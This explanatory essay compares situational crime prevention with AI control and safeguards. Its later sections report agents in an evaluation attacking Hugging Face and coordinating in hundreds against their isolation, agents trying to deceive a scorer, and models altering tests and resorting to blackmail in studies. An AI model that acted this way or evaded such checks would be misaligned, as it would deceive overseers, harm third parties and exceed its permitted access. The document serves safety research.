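# Opportunity reduction against adversaries smarter than the safeguard designers

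## Situational crime prevention and its use as a model for AI safeguards

Situational crime prevention seeks to prevent offences by changing the settings in which they occur, rather than the people who might commit them. Examples include ink tags on coats in shops and steering locks on cars. Ronald Clarke, a criminologist at the British government's Home Office and later at Rutgers University, developed the approach with colleagues from the 1970s onwards. In 2026 criminologists applied it to AI agents, AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own. People who build safeguards for such agents have arrived at similar ideas through computer security.

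### Changing the setting

Situational crime prevention grew out of research on rehabilitation. In the 1960s and 1970s, Home Office researchers studied the treatment of young offenders, and their results weakened confidence that treatment reduced crime. They also noticed that whether a boy absconded from a training school, or reoffended while living there, depended more on how the staff ran the school than on his background or personality. Clarke (1997), in *Situational Crime Prevention*, argued from such findings that criminologists had confused explaining crime with explaining criminals. A crime needs an opportunity as well as a willing offender, and a manager or an architect can often reduce the opportunity.

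Clarke defines situational crime prevention as measures that address "highly specific forms of crime", alter the immediate environment as systematically and permanently as possible, and make crime seem harder, riskier, less rewarding or less excusable to a wide range of offenders. This approach is often called opportunity reduction.

Situational crime prevention needs targets more specific than "burglary", because different kinds of burglary can need different measures. Clarke cites a study of a British city by Barry Poyner and Barry Webb, who found that thieves looking for cash or jewellery mostly went on foot to older houses near the centre. Thieves looking for televisions needed a car, and they worked in newer suburbs where they could park close by without attracting attention. Poyner and Webb therefore recommended better security at the point of entry in the inner city and, in the suburbs,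 making parking places and roads easier for residents to watch.

The standard list of measures, the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Twenty Five Techniques of Situational Prevention*, has five families with five techniques in each.

| Family | Everyday example | How the example works |
|---|---|---|
| Increase the effort | Steering column locks | A thief has to defeat the lock before driving away |
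| Increase the risks | Better street lighting | Passers-by are more likely to see an offender |
| Reduce the rewards | Ink tags on clothes | Forcing the tag off stains the garment and spoils its value |
| Reduce provocations | Separate enclosures for rival football fans | Hostile groups have less chance to start a fight |
| Remove excuses | Roadside boards showing a driver's speed | A driver can no longer claim not to have noticed |

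Few of these measures make an offence impossible. According to *Situational measures and mechanisms*, a textbook chapter on the approach, they succeed if enough people see the balance of effort, risk and reward as so changed that they decide against the offence.

### Rational choice and displacement

That test is based on the rational choice perspective, which Clarke developed with Derek Cornish in the 1980s. On this view, offenders want money, status, sex or excitement and make choices about how to get it, though the choices can be rudimentary and time, ability and information all limit them. This is called bounded rationality, which means choosing sensibly within one's limits and settling for what is good enough. Clarke contrasted it with the economist's picture of a person who calculates the best course, which fits badly with the recklessness of much crime. The College of Policing's *What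 is situational crime prevention?* (2022), a guidance page for British police, is closer to the economist's picture, as it describes offenders as needing to maximise reward while minimising risk. The difference matters because a measure can work very well on people who settle for good enough and still fail against someone who searches thoroughly for a way round it.

Suppose a crime is worth *b* to a particular person, who weighs the expected effort and risk at *c*. The person offends if *b* is greater than *c*. A new lock that adds *d* to the effort and risk stops the people for whom *b* lies between *c* and *c + d*, but not those with a larger *b*. A measure can therefore cut a crime rate sharply without stopping the most determined offenders. That is a success for a shop, but a much weaker result where a single offence would be a disaster. The size of *d* also depends on the offender, since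 the same lock gives a skilled thief less trouble than a clumsy one.

Whether a measure deters offenders also depends on how they perceive it. In 1997 Clarke reworded the headings of the list to refer to perceived effort, perceived risk and anticipated reward. According to the textbook chapter, a dummy security camera can deter people who believe it records.

Cornish added the idea of a crime script, the sequence of steps that an offence requires. A joyrider has to gather tools, enter a car park, wait without attracting notice, choose a car, break in and drive out. Failure at any step ends the attempt, so the designer does not need to defend every step equally well, and an early step may be the easiest to block.

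The oldest objection to opportunity reduction is that it merely displaces crime, meaning that a blocked offender moves to another target, place, time, method or offence. An early example came from steering locks, which manufacturers fitted to all new cars in England from January 1971. Home Office researchers compared thefts in London before and after. In their figures, the number of new cars taken fell from 192 in 1969 to 47 in 1973, while the number of older cars rose from 725 to 871. The total went from 917 to 918. The locks had protected the cars fitted with them, but thieves had apparently switched to cars without them. Clarke maintained that displacement on this scale is unusual and that research has generally found rather little of it.

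### Options and motives

Most other crime policy targets the offender. Courts punish, prisons confine or rehabilitate, and families and schools try to bring up children who do not want to steal. Situational prevention does not try to change the wish to steal. According to Clarke, liberal critics complained that it therefore tinkers with symptoms and distracts from causes such as unemployment and discrimination.

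The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a similar distinction for AI in the essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* Motivation control means shaping what an AI agent wants, and option control means shaping the options available to it. Carlsmith pictures an agent comparing its best "rogue" option, one that involves gaining or keeping power in ways nobody intended, with its best alternative. The comparison depends on the steps the rogue option requires, its chance of success, and what success or failure would bring. It also depends on the agent's motives, such as how much it wants the power and how strongly it objects to those steps.

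Option control, as Carlsmith uses the term, holds motives fixed and works on everything else. A designer can remove rogue options or make them less likely to succeed, and Clarke's measures to raise effort and risk do much the same for crime. A designer can also make the cooperative alternative more attractive. Clarke's list includes modest versions of this, such as litter bins, which make it easier to obey the law.

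Situational crime prevention is an imperfect model for AI safeguards, because removing excuses and reducing provocations depend on the offender's conscience and emotions. A speed display works best on a driver who already thinks speeding is wrong, and separating rival fans matters because fans lose their tempers. Some criminologists hold that conscience and emotion affect behaviour independently of how offenders weigh effort, risk and reward. If they are right, a designer facing an adversary with neither conscience nor emotion would have to rely on making offences harder, riskier and less rewarding.

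As Carlsmith points out, societies make crime difficult and also teach children that it is wrong, and both affect the crime rate. Carlsmith complains that the debate over AI dwells on two extremes: an AI that people could trust with any amount of power, and safeguards that hold however bad the AI's motives are. Much of what restrains people falls between these extremes.

Criminologists have now carried Clarke's families over to AI agents explicitly. Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026), in *Deviant Machines*, examined 18 incidents in which agents broke rules, most of them during training or testing, and matched remedies to four of the families:

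- **Effort:** isolate the agent's working environment from outside systems, and verify the isolation.
- **Risk:** monitor the agent, but keep the monitor's findings out of the calculation that rewards it during training, so that training does not teach it to hide.
- **Reward:** check that the agent did the work for which it receives credit, and give it a permitted way to stop when it cannot finish.
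- **Excuses:** state plainly which systems the agent may touch.

Lemieux and Abouzeid also find provocations in the record, in tasks that had no permitted solution. Because they expect displacement, they advise developers to look for it after every new countermeasure. The record includes only incidents that somebody noticed and disclosed, and Lemieux and Abouzeid present the comparison as plausible and useful, without claiming to have tested the theory's causes.

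*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach by comparing AI models to disloyal employees. It argues that government agencies and their contractors should treat the AI models they deploy as possible insider threats, because those models have authorised access to sensitive information and networks. An employer can limit what an employee can open, copy or send without knowing the employee's intentions.

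### AI control, red teams and control evaluations

Developers' first defence against a harmful AI system is alignment, the attempt to give it the aims they intend. In Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (2026), Rohin Shah, who leads a safety team at Google DeepMind, asked how developers could limit the harm if that defence failed. AI control refers to safeguards meant to prevent serious harm even if the AI system is trying to cause it. These safeguards generally limit the tools and data an AI agent can use and monitor its behaviour for signs of trouble. Shah said the company had borrowed heavily from security against malicious employees, but added that "AI is systematically different from humans". For example, an AI agent might act far faster and on a larger scale than a single rogue employee could.

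*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also gives the older engineering meaning of "control", which is regulating a running system, often through feedback, so that it behaves as desired despite disturbances. A thermostat does this for a room, where disturbances such as cold weather don't adapt to the thermostat. AI control has to allow for a system that might study the controls and look for their weak points.

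Designers test safeguards with an opponent because a smarter adversary may find weaknesses they missed. The US government's NIST glossary of computer security gives the usual definition of a *red team* as a group of people with permission to imitate a potential adversary's attack so that the defenders can improve. In AI safety, the red team may also include AI systems. A control evaluation is a test in which a red team plays the part of a hostile AI against a set of safeguards. If the safeguards fail to stop the red team from causing the forbidden harm, the designers have found a weakness to repair.

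If the red team fails to defeat the safeguards, the result is harder to interpret. *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025), a policy paper addressed to US defence and intelligence bodies, sets two conditions for relying on a control evaluation: evidence that the red team was at least as good at defeating the safeguards as a misaligned AI could be, and evidence that the safeguards will work at least as well in real use as in the test. The first condition becomes difficult to meet once the AI is better at defeating safeguards than anyone available for the red team.

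### When the adversary is the abler party

Situational prevention appeals to designers because they don't need to reform the adversary or understand its motives, as long as they can outdo it at the point where it would act. Clarke could usually assume that they could, because the offenders bus companies and car manufacturers faced did not know more about the safeguards than the people who designed them. This leaves open whether the approach works against an adversary more capable than the designers.

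A safeguard's protective life is the time between its introduction and the point at which adversaries can routinely defeat it. A safe that nobody can yet crack stops safe-cracking only until somebody learns how. Clarke's advice to make changes as permanent as possible suits an adversary that learns slowly. If the adversary improves faster than the designer renews the safeguards, each safeguard spends more of its time in service already defeated. Testing and replacing safeguards more often would help, provided the designer can keep up.

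The other worry is that an adversary with a large enough advantage in ability may find a course of action the designer did not consider, even if the adversary never improves. Clarke asked designers to study a highly specific form of crime and then block it, which assumes that they know what the crime looks like. Carlsmith calls the extreme case "superhuman strategies", which people could not devise for themselves or could not recognise while an AI was carrying them out. Replacing safeguards more often does not block a route that nobody knows about, and a red team no more capable than the designer may well overlook it too.

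## The offender that situational prevention assumes

Clarke and his colleagues studied crimes rather than criminals, and for years they did not spell out what sort of offender they had in mind. Cornish and Clarke (2003) did so in *Opportunities, Precipitators and Criminal Decisions*, a reply to a critic. They describe a composite figure, the "anti-social predator", who has already decided to offend, has few scruples, and searches a street or car park for the target that offers the most reward for the least effort and risk. The crimes that researchers studied first, such as car theft, burglary, robbery and vandalism, did much to shape this figure. Cornish and Clarke acknowledge that some of their assumptions are simplifications, but consider them good enough for practical work.

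The critic, Richard Wortley, was mainly concerned with the predator's motives. For a designer who may face an abler adversary, the predator's abilities matter more, and here situational prevention makes four separate assumptions:

- Offenders settle for choices that are good enough.
- They have limited skill, tools and time.
- They seldom invent new methods, and new methods spread slowly.
- They are about as intelligent as the people who design the safeguards.

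Any one of these assumptions can be false while the others are true. For instance, a dull thief may own excellent tools.

### Choices that are good enough

Some shops hang clothes with the hooks facing alternate ways, so that a thief cannot sweep an armful off the rail. The thief can still take the garments one at a time, but that takes longer and makes it more likely that somebody will notice. Such measures depend on bounded rationality. They can be circumvented, but they work because most people don't notice how or don't think it's worth the effort. The dummy camera is an extreme case, because it deters only people who think it might be real.

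Interviews with offenders broadly support the assumption. According to Clarke, studies of residential burglars in the 1970s showed that avoiding risk and effort strongly influenced their choice of target, and later interviews with shoplifters, car thieves, muggers and robbers generally produced similar findings. Offenders also paid much closer attention to the immediate chance of getting caught than to the punishment that might follow, whereas someone who calculated thoroughly would weigh both.

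However, people tidy up their reasons afterwards, so an interview is a poor record of a decision. In *Learning on the job*, Nee, van Gelder and colleagues (2019) instead had 56 experienced burglars in prison, 50 other offenders and 55 non-offenders commit a mock burglary in a virtual neighbourhood. Comparing the groups helps to separate what burglars have learned from what anybody would do in a stranger's house. Nee and colleagues interpret burglary through the psychology of expertise, which they present as an extension of the rational choice perspective.

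Expertise supports the assumption that offenders settle for good-enough choices, but it weakens the assumption that their skill is limited. Practised people in most trades work largely from habit, which saves effort and keeps them to what has worked before. Meenaghan, Nee and colleagues found this pattern in interviews with 70 experienced burglars, reported in *Expertise, Emotion and Specialization in the Development of Persistent Burglary*. A desire for excitement had strongly influenced their first burglaries, but over time the excitement faded and habit replaced it. A burglar who works from habit doesn't search every possible way into a house, but is still more skilled than a beginner, which should worry designers.

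### Skill, tools and time

Locks, strengthened glass and controls on weapons all depend on offenders lacking something they need. Ekblom and Tilley (2000), in *Going equipped*, argue that offenders can exploit an opportunity only if they have the resources to do so. An open upstairs window is an opportunity only for a burglar with a ladder. Offenders' resources also change as technology and society change, so a target can become easier to attack even if the target itself stays the same.

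A lack of resources can defeat an adversary who fully understands what a device does. In *Can We Make Crime Prevention Adaptive by Learning from Other Evolutionary Struggles?* (1999), Paul Ekblom, who worked on crime prevention at the Home Office, describes how the Huns could not use Chinese crossbows. They had no workshops to maintain the mechanisms, and they could not shoot the short bolts from their own bows.

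The best measurements of a safeguard of this kind come from car theft. An engine immobiliser blocks a car's electrical circuits when the key is not in the ignition. This prevents hot-wiring, which had been the usual way to start a stolen car. European Union rules required an immobiliser in every new passenger car from October 1998, but manufacturers began fitting them earlier, in some models in 1995 and in others as late as 1998. Van Ours and Vollaard (2013), in *The Engine Immobilizer*, treated this staggered introduction as a natural experiment. They compared theft rates for 24 models in the Netherlands between 1995 and 2008, allowing for the model, its age, the calendar year and the year of manufacture. They had to allow for age because a car's risk of theft varies with its age, whether or not it has an immobiliser.

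The immobiliser cut a car's risk of theft by 72 per cent. Thefts of cars without one rose by an estimated 26 per cent once protected cars were on the market, though this estimate is imprecise. Subtracting the second figure from the first gives a net fall of 46 per cent. The published version of the study, *The engine immobiliser* (2016), reports a net reduction of 40 per cent. On its figures, preventing one theft meant fitting the device to 34 cars at 50 euros each, a cost of 1,700 euros. In the United States, Farrell (2025), in *The great American car crime decline*, also found a reduction, with thefts of vehicles with immobilisers falling by 80 per cent relative to a matched control group.

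Thieves' responses to the immobiliser are better evidence of their abilities than the theft totals. For the first few years, an immobiliser that met the European standard was almost impossible to defeat. To take a new car, a thief had to steal the key, perhaps from a showroom or a jacket in a restaurant, or haul the car away on a flatbed truck. These methods required little ingenuity but more time, effort and risk than hot-wiring, and the fall in thefts suggests that many thieves found them too much trouble.

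The Dutch figures are also weak evidence that thieves judged their targets only roughly. An immobiliser is invisible from the street. Cars from the last year before the device became standard had no more protection than older ones, but they had a lower theft rate. Van Ours and Vollaard suggest that thieves mistook them for protected cars, although the data are too limited to confirm this. Dutch number plates show roughly when a car was made, so a patient thief could have looked up when each model changed and targeted the newest unprotected cars.

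### Methods that change slowly

Clarke's advice to make changes as permanent as possible depends on offenders being slow to find ways around them. The Dutch car fleet takes about 25 years to replace, so a security device that manufacturers choose today will still be on the road long after they have thought of a better one. If thieves learn to defeat it in the third year, they can use that method for another two decades.

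Uniform protection also depends on offenders being slow to invent new methods. Fitting the same lock or alarm to every house in a neighbourhood is cheap, but as Ekblom points out, a burglar who has worked out how to get into one house can then get into them all. The saving is worthwhile only while such discoveries are rare or the few people who make them don't pass them on.

The assumption held for some time with immobilisers. Specialist thieves took about ten years to find a way to disable the device itself. Their method required preparation and technical knowledge that casual thieves lacked, so immobilisers probably protected against other thieves for longer.

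The speed at which methods for defeating a safeguard spread may depend on how designers introduce it. Britain put steering locks only on new cars, while Germany required them on all cars. Clarke has speculated that the German decision broke a cycle in which car thieves recruited newcomers, taught them and improved their techniques. In Britain, he suggests, thieves could keep stealing unprotected cars while they gradually worked out how to beat the locks. The two countries differed in other ways too, but if Clarke is right, Germany kept new methods rare partly by depriving thieves of easy cars to learn on.

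Reviews of displacement offer a broader test, since an offender who cannot use the old method may look for a new one. Guerette and Bowers (2009) found 102 evaluations, among more than 200 of situational measures, that allowed some check for displacement. They also looked for its opposite, diffusion of benefits, in which crime falls beyond the people, places or times that a measure protects. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* gives their results by type.

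| What changed | Checks | Displacement found | Diffusion of benefits found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 62 (23%) | 100 (37%) |
| Offence | 140 | 36 (26%) | 22 (16%) |
| Target | 80 | 26 (33%) | 19 (24%) |
| Method | 49 | 11 (22%) | 6 (12%) |
| Time | 31 | 11 (36%) | 5 (16%) |
| All | 572 | 146 (26%) | 152 (27%) |

Displacement was no more common than diffusion of benefits. In 13 of the studies, Guerette and Bowers could weigh the crime that moved elsewhere against the original reduction, and on average the measures still had a net benefit. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing says displacement rates are modest partly because offenders prefer places, targets and tactics close to those they have used before, and because even highly motivated offenders need time to learn something different.

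These percentages are a rougher guide to abler adversaries than they may seem. Fewer than one in ten checks concerned a change of method, the kind of displacement that matters most to a lock designer. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, the two reviewers who coded each study recorded whether the evidence was "consistent with" displacement, so a yes does not prove that displacement happened. Researchers also miss some displacement, for example when offenders turn to internet fraud or move to a district whose records the researchers cannot obtain.

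The averages mix different kinds of offender, too. Career criminals are more likely than opportunists to carry on after a setback and to learn new skills. If most of the people whom a measure affects are opportunists, the overall rate will be low whatever the specialists do. Results also depend on when an evaluation ends. One that stopped after five years would have found that thieves could not disable the immobiliser.

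### Offenders as clever as the designer

Criminologists no longer fully accept this picture. Ekblom argues that crime merely "gets shunted around a little" only if criminals are mostly not very talented or innovative and the observer takes a short-term view. Over a longer period, the more intelligent and enterprising offenders work out how to get past existing measures, and designers have to respond, in what amounts to an arms race. Ekblom warns that preventive methods will become obsolete if their designers do not keep adapting them.

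Clarke and Cornish always allowed for competent offenders. Their "predator" has enough knowledge and experience to keep risk and effort low. They expected situational measures to disrupt everyone from novices to professionals, but conceded that with professionals the aim was to reduce offending rather than prevent it.

*What Do We Know About the Psychology of Insider Threats?* (Ruohonen and Saddiqa, 2024) reviews 82 papers, most of them from computer science. These papers usually assume that malicious insiders choose rationally within limits. But many documented cases involved system administrators, programmers and other technical staff, and Ruohonen and Saddiqa report that technical competence tends to weaken deterrence. They cite only one study for this, and they complain that there is no readily available public data on insiders who have been caught.

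The assumption of similar intelligence has lasted better. Ekblom makes it in his paper when comparing criminals with bacteria. Bacteria develop resistance to a drug blindly, one mutation at a time, and each mutation has to bring an immediate advantage. Medical researchers can exploit this by devising several drugs, or treatments aimed at precise points in the bacteria's DNA, that bacteria can't easily evolve around. People can plan, and will accept a loss now for a larger gain later. Given that "offender and defender are of similar intelligence", Ekblom asks what problems a designer could set that human offenders would find hard to solve even if they knew how the defence worked. His suggestions rely on differences in resources. One is encryption that would take more computing power and time to break than the offender has.

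Ekblom raises the equal intelligence of offenders and designers as a difficulty, because it makes thieves harder to beat than microbes, but it is also reassuring. If the two sides are equally clever, either could in principle anticipate whatever the other thinks of. Much of situational prevention's working method relies on this. Designers write out a crime script and look for the step that is easiest to block, or they try to "think thief", as Ekblom puts it, and imagine how somebody would attack their own product. Both exercises can uncover only the attacks that designers can imagine.

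Designers often fail to anticipate attacks even by ordinary thieves. In *Gearing Up Against Crime*, Ekblom complains that they overlook how people might steal or misuse what they make, and that the public lives with the consequences for years, until the cars or buildings are replaced. In most such cases, the designers were intelligent enough but had not thought much about crime. They would do better if they asked a police officer or a burglar, except against an adversary cleverer than anyone they could ask.

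Offenders who are only as intelligent as the designers can still find weaknesses the designers missed. Ekblom imagines a small number of expert preventers working through possible future crimes while "an army of entrepreneurial offenders" searches for the same openings. A large group may come across a weakness that no single member was clever enough to predict. But once somebody has used a new method, a designer of equal intelligence can usually understand it and respond.

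Interviews, displacement reviews and the immobiliser study all bear on the first three assumptions. None of them could have tested the fourth, because both sides were human in every case. The success of car security shows that competent engineers can hold off human thieves for years, but not how the same engineers would fare against an opponent much better at engineering than they are, as a future AI agent might be.

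### Whether a locked door needs a theory of the offender

A practical person might reply that none of this matters, because a locked door stops people however clever they are and whatever they are thinking.

The reply is partly right, but it applies to far fewer measures than it seems to. Some measures block an act for anyone who lacks a certain key, tool or piece of knowledge. Others only discourage the act by making it slower, riskier or less profitable. *Situational measures and mechanisms* places most of Clarke's techniques in the second group. A street light or a speed camera does not deter a person who does not care about being seen. Discouragement works only through the offender's judgement, so a designer who relies on it assumes a theory of that judgement, even if nobody has written the theory down.

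Blocking measures do not depend on the assumption about good-enough choices. If a door will not open, it makes no difference how carefully the offender has weighed the benefits of opening it. Blocking measures still depend on the other three assumptions: the lock is beyond the offender's skill and tools, nobody has found and shared a way to pick it, and the designer has not overlooked a window.

Blocking one act may also fail to prevent the harm. The immobiliser very nearly blocked hot-wiring, but it only discouraged car theft, because thieves could still take the key or tow the car. The 40 per cent net reduction depended on how many of them chose to do so. Britain's change from toxic coal gas to non-toxic natural gas had a similar effect on suicide. In Birmingham, suicides by domestic gas fell from 87 in 1962 to 12 in 1970 as the gas became less toxic. This part of the effect did not depend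 on anyone's state of mind, because the new gas was not poisonous. The total number of suicides also fell substantially, which required a psychological explanation, since other methods remained and many people evidently did not turn to them.

A designer can't count on such forbearance from someone determined to get round a block. The designer has to identify every route to the harm and cover them all. Belgium's fort at Eben Emael, one of Ekblom's examples, was immensely strong, but in 1940 German troops landed on top of it in gliders.

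## How far AI agents resemble that offender

Campedelli (2025), in *A Criminology of Machines*, asked whether machines will simply mimic people, and whether theories of crime developed for people can explain how AI agents behave with one another. By late 2026 researchers had enough incidents and experiments to begin answering these questions. Nearly all of this evidence comes from agents that broke rules while trying to complete an assigned task. Cornish and Clarke's predator, by contrast, has decided to offend before choosing a target. The evidence is therefore a better guide to how agents choose, work and learn from each other than to what a hostile AI would do.

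### Which theories fit the incidents

Lemieux and Abouzeid compared their 18 incidents with 11 families of criminological theory. For each theory, they worked out what the incident reports should contain if the theory applied to AI agents, then looked for that evidence. They rated a theory a fit if a first-hand source directly documented the expected pattern, and partial if they had to infer the pattern or found it only in controlled studies. They judged that a theory broke down if the record contradicted something it required.

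| Theory | Its explanation of rule-breaking | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine activity and situational prevention | A likely offender meets a suitable target with no capable guardian present | Fit | The theory leaves motive out |
| Differential opportunity | Illegitimate means are within reach | Fit | Agents had such means available in each group of incidents |
| Strain | The legitimate routes to a goal are blocked | Partial | The sequence of events matches, but nobody has compared blocked tasks with feasible ones |
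| Bounded rational choice | Offenders weigh their options within limits | Partial | Agents compared options but bore no cost |
| Self-control | Offenders are impulsive and short-sighted | Does not carry over | Agents persisted for hours or days |

Opportunity-based theory transfers best to AI agents because it requires few assumptions about the offender. Routine activity theory takes the supply of likely offenders as given and explains crime through targets and guardians. A researcher can apply it to AI agents without deciding what, if anything, they want.

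A theory that assumes almost nothing about the offender is hard for any record to contradict, which makes the fit less impressive. Designers can still use the theory to decide where to put a safeguard, whether on the agent, on the target or in the setting where they meet. Whether extra effort or risk would change an agent's behaviour depends on how the agent chooses, and on that point Lemieux and Abouzeid found only a partial match. Within situational prevention, they found a closer match in Richard Wortley's work than in Clarke's list of 25 techniques. Wortley, a critic of Cornish and Clarke, lists features of a setting that bring on an offence, such as pressure from peers or apparent permission.

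The record can't show how often agents break rules. Lemieux and Abouzeid had no comparison cases in which agents faced the same opportunities and left them alone, and many of the 18 incidents are related because they come from the same organisation and environment. Developers also miss incidents. In two cases at OpenAI, monitors covered only 20 per cent of the samples, and Anthropic missed one of four incidents when it first searched its own records. Only the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported how many runs it had examined. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity evaluation, which it deliberately ran with some of the usual safeguards switched off.

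Selection bias probably also makes agents look more persistent than they usually are, because an agent that tries one forbidden thing and gives up leaves little for anyone to notice or publish.

### Settling for good enough

Agents in the incidents compared options, changed tactics and moved to easier routes, much as Clarke's offenders do. They also acted on poor information. In July 2026, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found from the agents' written reasoning that they expected an automated scorer to check how they had reached their answers. The scorer made no such check. According to OpenAI, most of the agents already had a correct answer. A dummy camera may deter a thief, but a large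 group of the agents responded to the imagined check by spending days trying to deceive it.

Lemieux and Abouzeid rate AI agents as a partial match for bounded rational choice because an agent loses nothing by breaking rules. The losses fall on the developer, the testing partner and the victim. A safeguard works by increasing the effort and risk that an offender expects. For a burglar, these include tiredness and a greater chance of prison, but they may matter to an AI agent only so far as they make success less likely.

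"No cost" is a little too strong, because the agents in the July incident went to great lengths to avoid disqualification. But the risk of disqualification did not restrain all of them. Wijk and colleagues describe some that volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own task, because the results would help the other agents.

Persistence most clearly distinguishes these agents from the impulsive offender of self-control theory. In each of the four Anthropic incidents, a single agent worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours, and the July incident went on for days. An agent can work this long and still be settling for good enough, because someone who settles keeps searching until they find an acceptable option or more searching no longer seems worth the trouble. In the OpenAI evaluation, perhaps 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks were impossible by the permitted method. An agent with one of those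 tasks could not find an acceptable option within the rules, and tiredness would not make it give up.

Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, measured impatience directly by giving seven models a questionnaire designed for people. Each of its 27 questions offered a choice between a smaller sum today and a larger sum later. Psychologists commonly put the present value of a sum *A*, due in *D* days, at *A*/(1 + *kD*), where a higher *k* means more impatience. Someone indifferent between $11 today and $30 in a week has a *k* of about 0.25. The models' median *k* ranged from 0.0003 to 0.006, which means their choices were very patient.

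A sentence about being under pressure raised *k* 2.8-fold in a fresh conversation, but 12.6-fold when it followed a first round of answers. Ozer and Nti suggest that the models treated the repeated question as a request for a different answer. If so, the models' impatience was mostly a response to the conversation, not a stable trait like the one criminologists measure in people.

The main experiment gave agents 20 small programming tasks that they could not fully complete without cheating. Each task came with a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. The instructions told the agent to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, but also stated that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. An agent cheated if it altered the tests or made its program satisfy the faulty one. In half the episodes, a notice warned that a human auditor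 would review every change. Each model completed 120 episodes.

| Model | Cheated without the notice | Cheated with the notice | Cheated overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 75% | 86% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 68% | 70% | 69% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67% | 63% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 43% | 69% |

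In Ozer and Nti's preregistered analysis of the first five models, the notice cut the odds of cheating by an estimated 40 per cent, but the uncertainty range included no effect, and the result was not statistically significant after correction for testing several hypotheses. The models differed widely. GPT-5.6 and Kimi cheated less when they saw the notice, though Ozer and Nti had not planned those comparisons and added Kimi and Gemini later.

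The behaviour of DeepSeek and Qwen is hard to explain with a theory based on perceived risk. Among the episodes in which they cheated, the share with reasoning about detection rose from 18 to 53 per cent for DeepSeek and from 17 to 62 per cent for Qwen, yet neither cheated noticeably less. Ozer and Nti point out that a sentence in the instructions is a weak guardian, since it announces surveillance without limiting what the agent can do. They did not test a real audit with consequences.

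Ozer and Nti repeated the tasks with a different sentence added, telling the agents that the specification took priority over any test that contradicted it and that reporting the conflict was acceptable. No agent cheated in 280 episodes. Without that sentence, the five models that cheated did so in 88 per cent of their matching episodes.

The added sentence resembles removing excuses, but it probably worked by clarifying which of the agents' two conflicting instructions came first, rather than by appealing to a conscience. An AI system trying to cause harm would have no such uncertainty to resolve.

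Offering an acceptable alternative can have a similar effect. Wiser Human, a small organisation, tested measures based on ideas from situational crime prevention and from companies' programmes against disloyal employees. These included channels for escalating a problem and bulletins about compliance. The tests placed ten models in a simulated workplace where blackmail would help an agent complete its task. Across all ten, the most effective measure cut the blackmail rate from 38.7 per cent to 0.85 per cent. Wiser Human acknowledges that the scenario is simplified. The result also fits more than one account of how agents choose, because an agent that calculated thoroughly might prefer the safe channel too.

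Ordinary work provides better evidence that agents settle for good enough. The research group Epoch AI gave models tasks its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards it applies to people. In October 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported an average score of 65 per cent for the two leading models. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard for an employee. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts.

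Agents accept a first attempt at work and then spend days trying to cheat a test, possibly because only the test gives them clear feedback. An agent gets no signal that its research plan is mediocre, but it can see that it has failed a test and try again. Safeguards often provide similar feedback, because an adversary can usually tell whether it has got past them.

The first assumption therefore holds only in part. Agents work with limited knowledge and often take an acceptable option when given one. But a designer can't rely on a long search to deter them. These studies also did not test how thoroughly an agent would search if it meant to do harm.

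### Skill, tools and time

The Epoch results are also evidence that AI agents have limited skill, but their skill is uneven. A model that plans research poorly may still write excellent software, and AI already surpasses human experts at some technical work. A designer who relies on an agent's lack of skill needs evidence that the agent lacks the particular skill that would defeat the safeguard.

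Tools are easier to limit. The designer of an AI agent's working environment decides much of what the agent can reach, whereas a householder can't control which burglars own a ladder. Agents found illegitimate means where designers left them available, so Lemieux and Abouzeid rated differential opportunity a fit. They also cite OpenAI's report of a hundredfold reduction when its agents ran under the arrangements it uses for its products. Those arrangements combine several safeguards, so it is unclear from the figure which of them mattered.

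The assumption of limited time fits AI agents least well. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July evaluation, some with budgets large enough to run for many days. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of them used a shared message board, although they were supposed to work in isolation. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and roughly 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

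The agents divided up projects, assigned tasks and passed on results, and one agent coordinated hundreds of others. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Limits on what one agent can do in one session are therefore a poor guide to what many can do together. Human gangs pool effort too, but an accomplice wants a share of the proceeds and may talk to the police. The agents sometimes duplicated work or fell into conflict.

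Three investigators had six days at OpenAI to study the transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). This was far more than they could read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They found errors in that analysis and expect that others remain. The number of participants and the volume of messages are more certain than the account of how well the group worked.

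Only the limit on tools in the second assumption remains dependable, and only where designers enforce it. Limits on skill vary from task to task, and the limit on time depends mostly on how long the operator lets agents run and how many of them can communicate.

### How fast methods appear and spread

Specialist car thieves took about ten years to work out how to disable the immobiliser. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary of the longer report, that agents in the July evaluation developed a general way to cheat within four hours. The comparison is loose, since cheating on a test differs from stealing a car and the agents mistakenly believed they still had to deceive the scorer. Even so, designers used to a gap of years would have had no time to respond.

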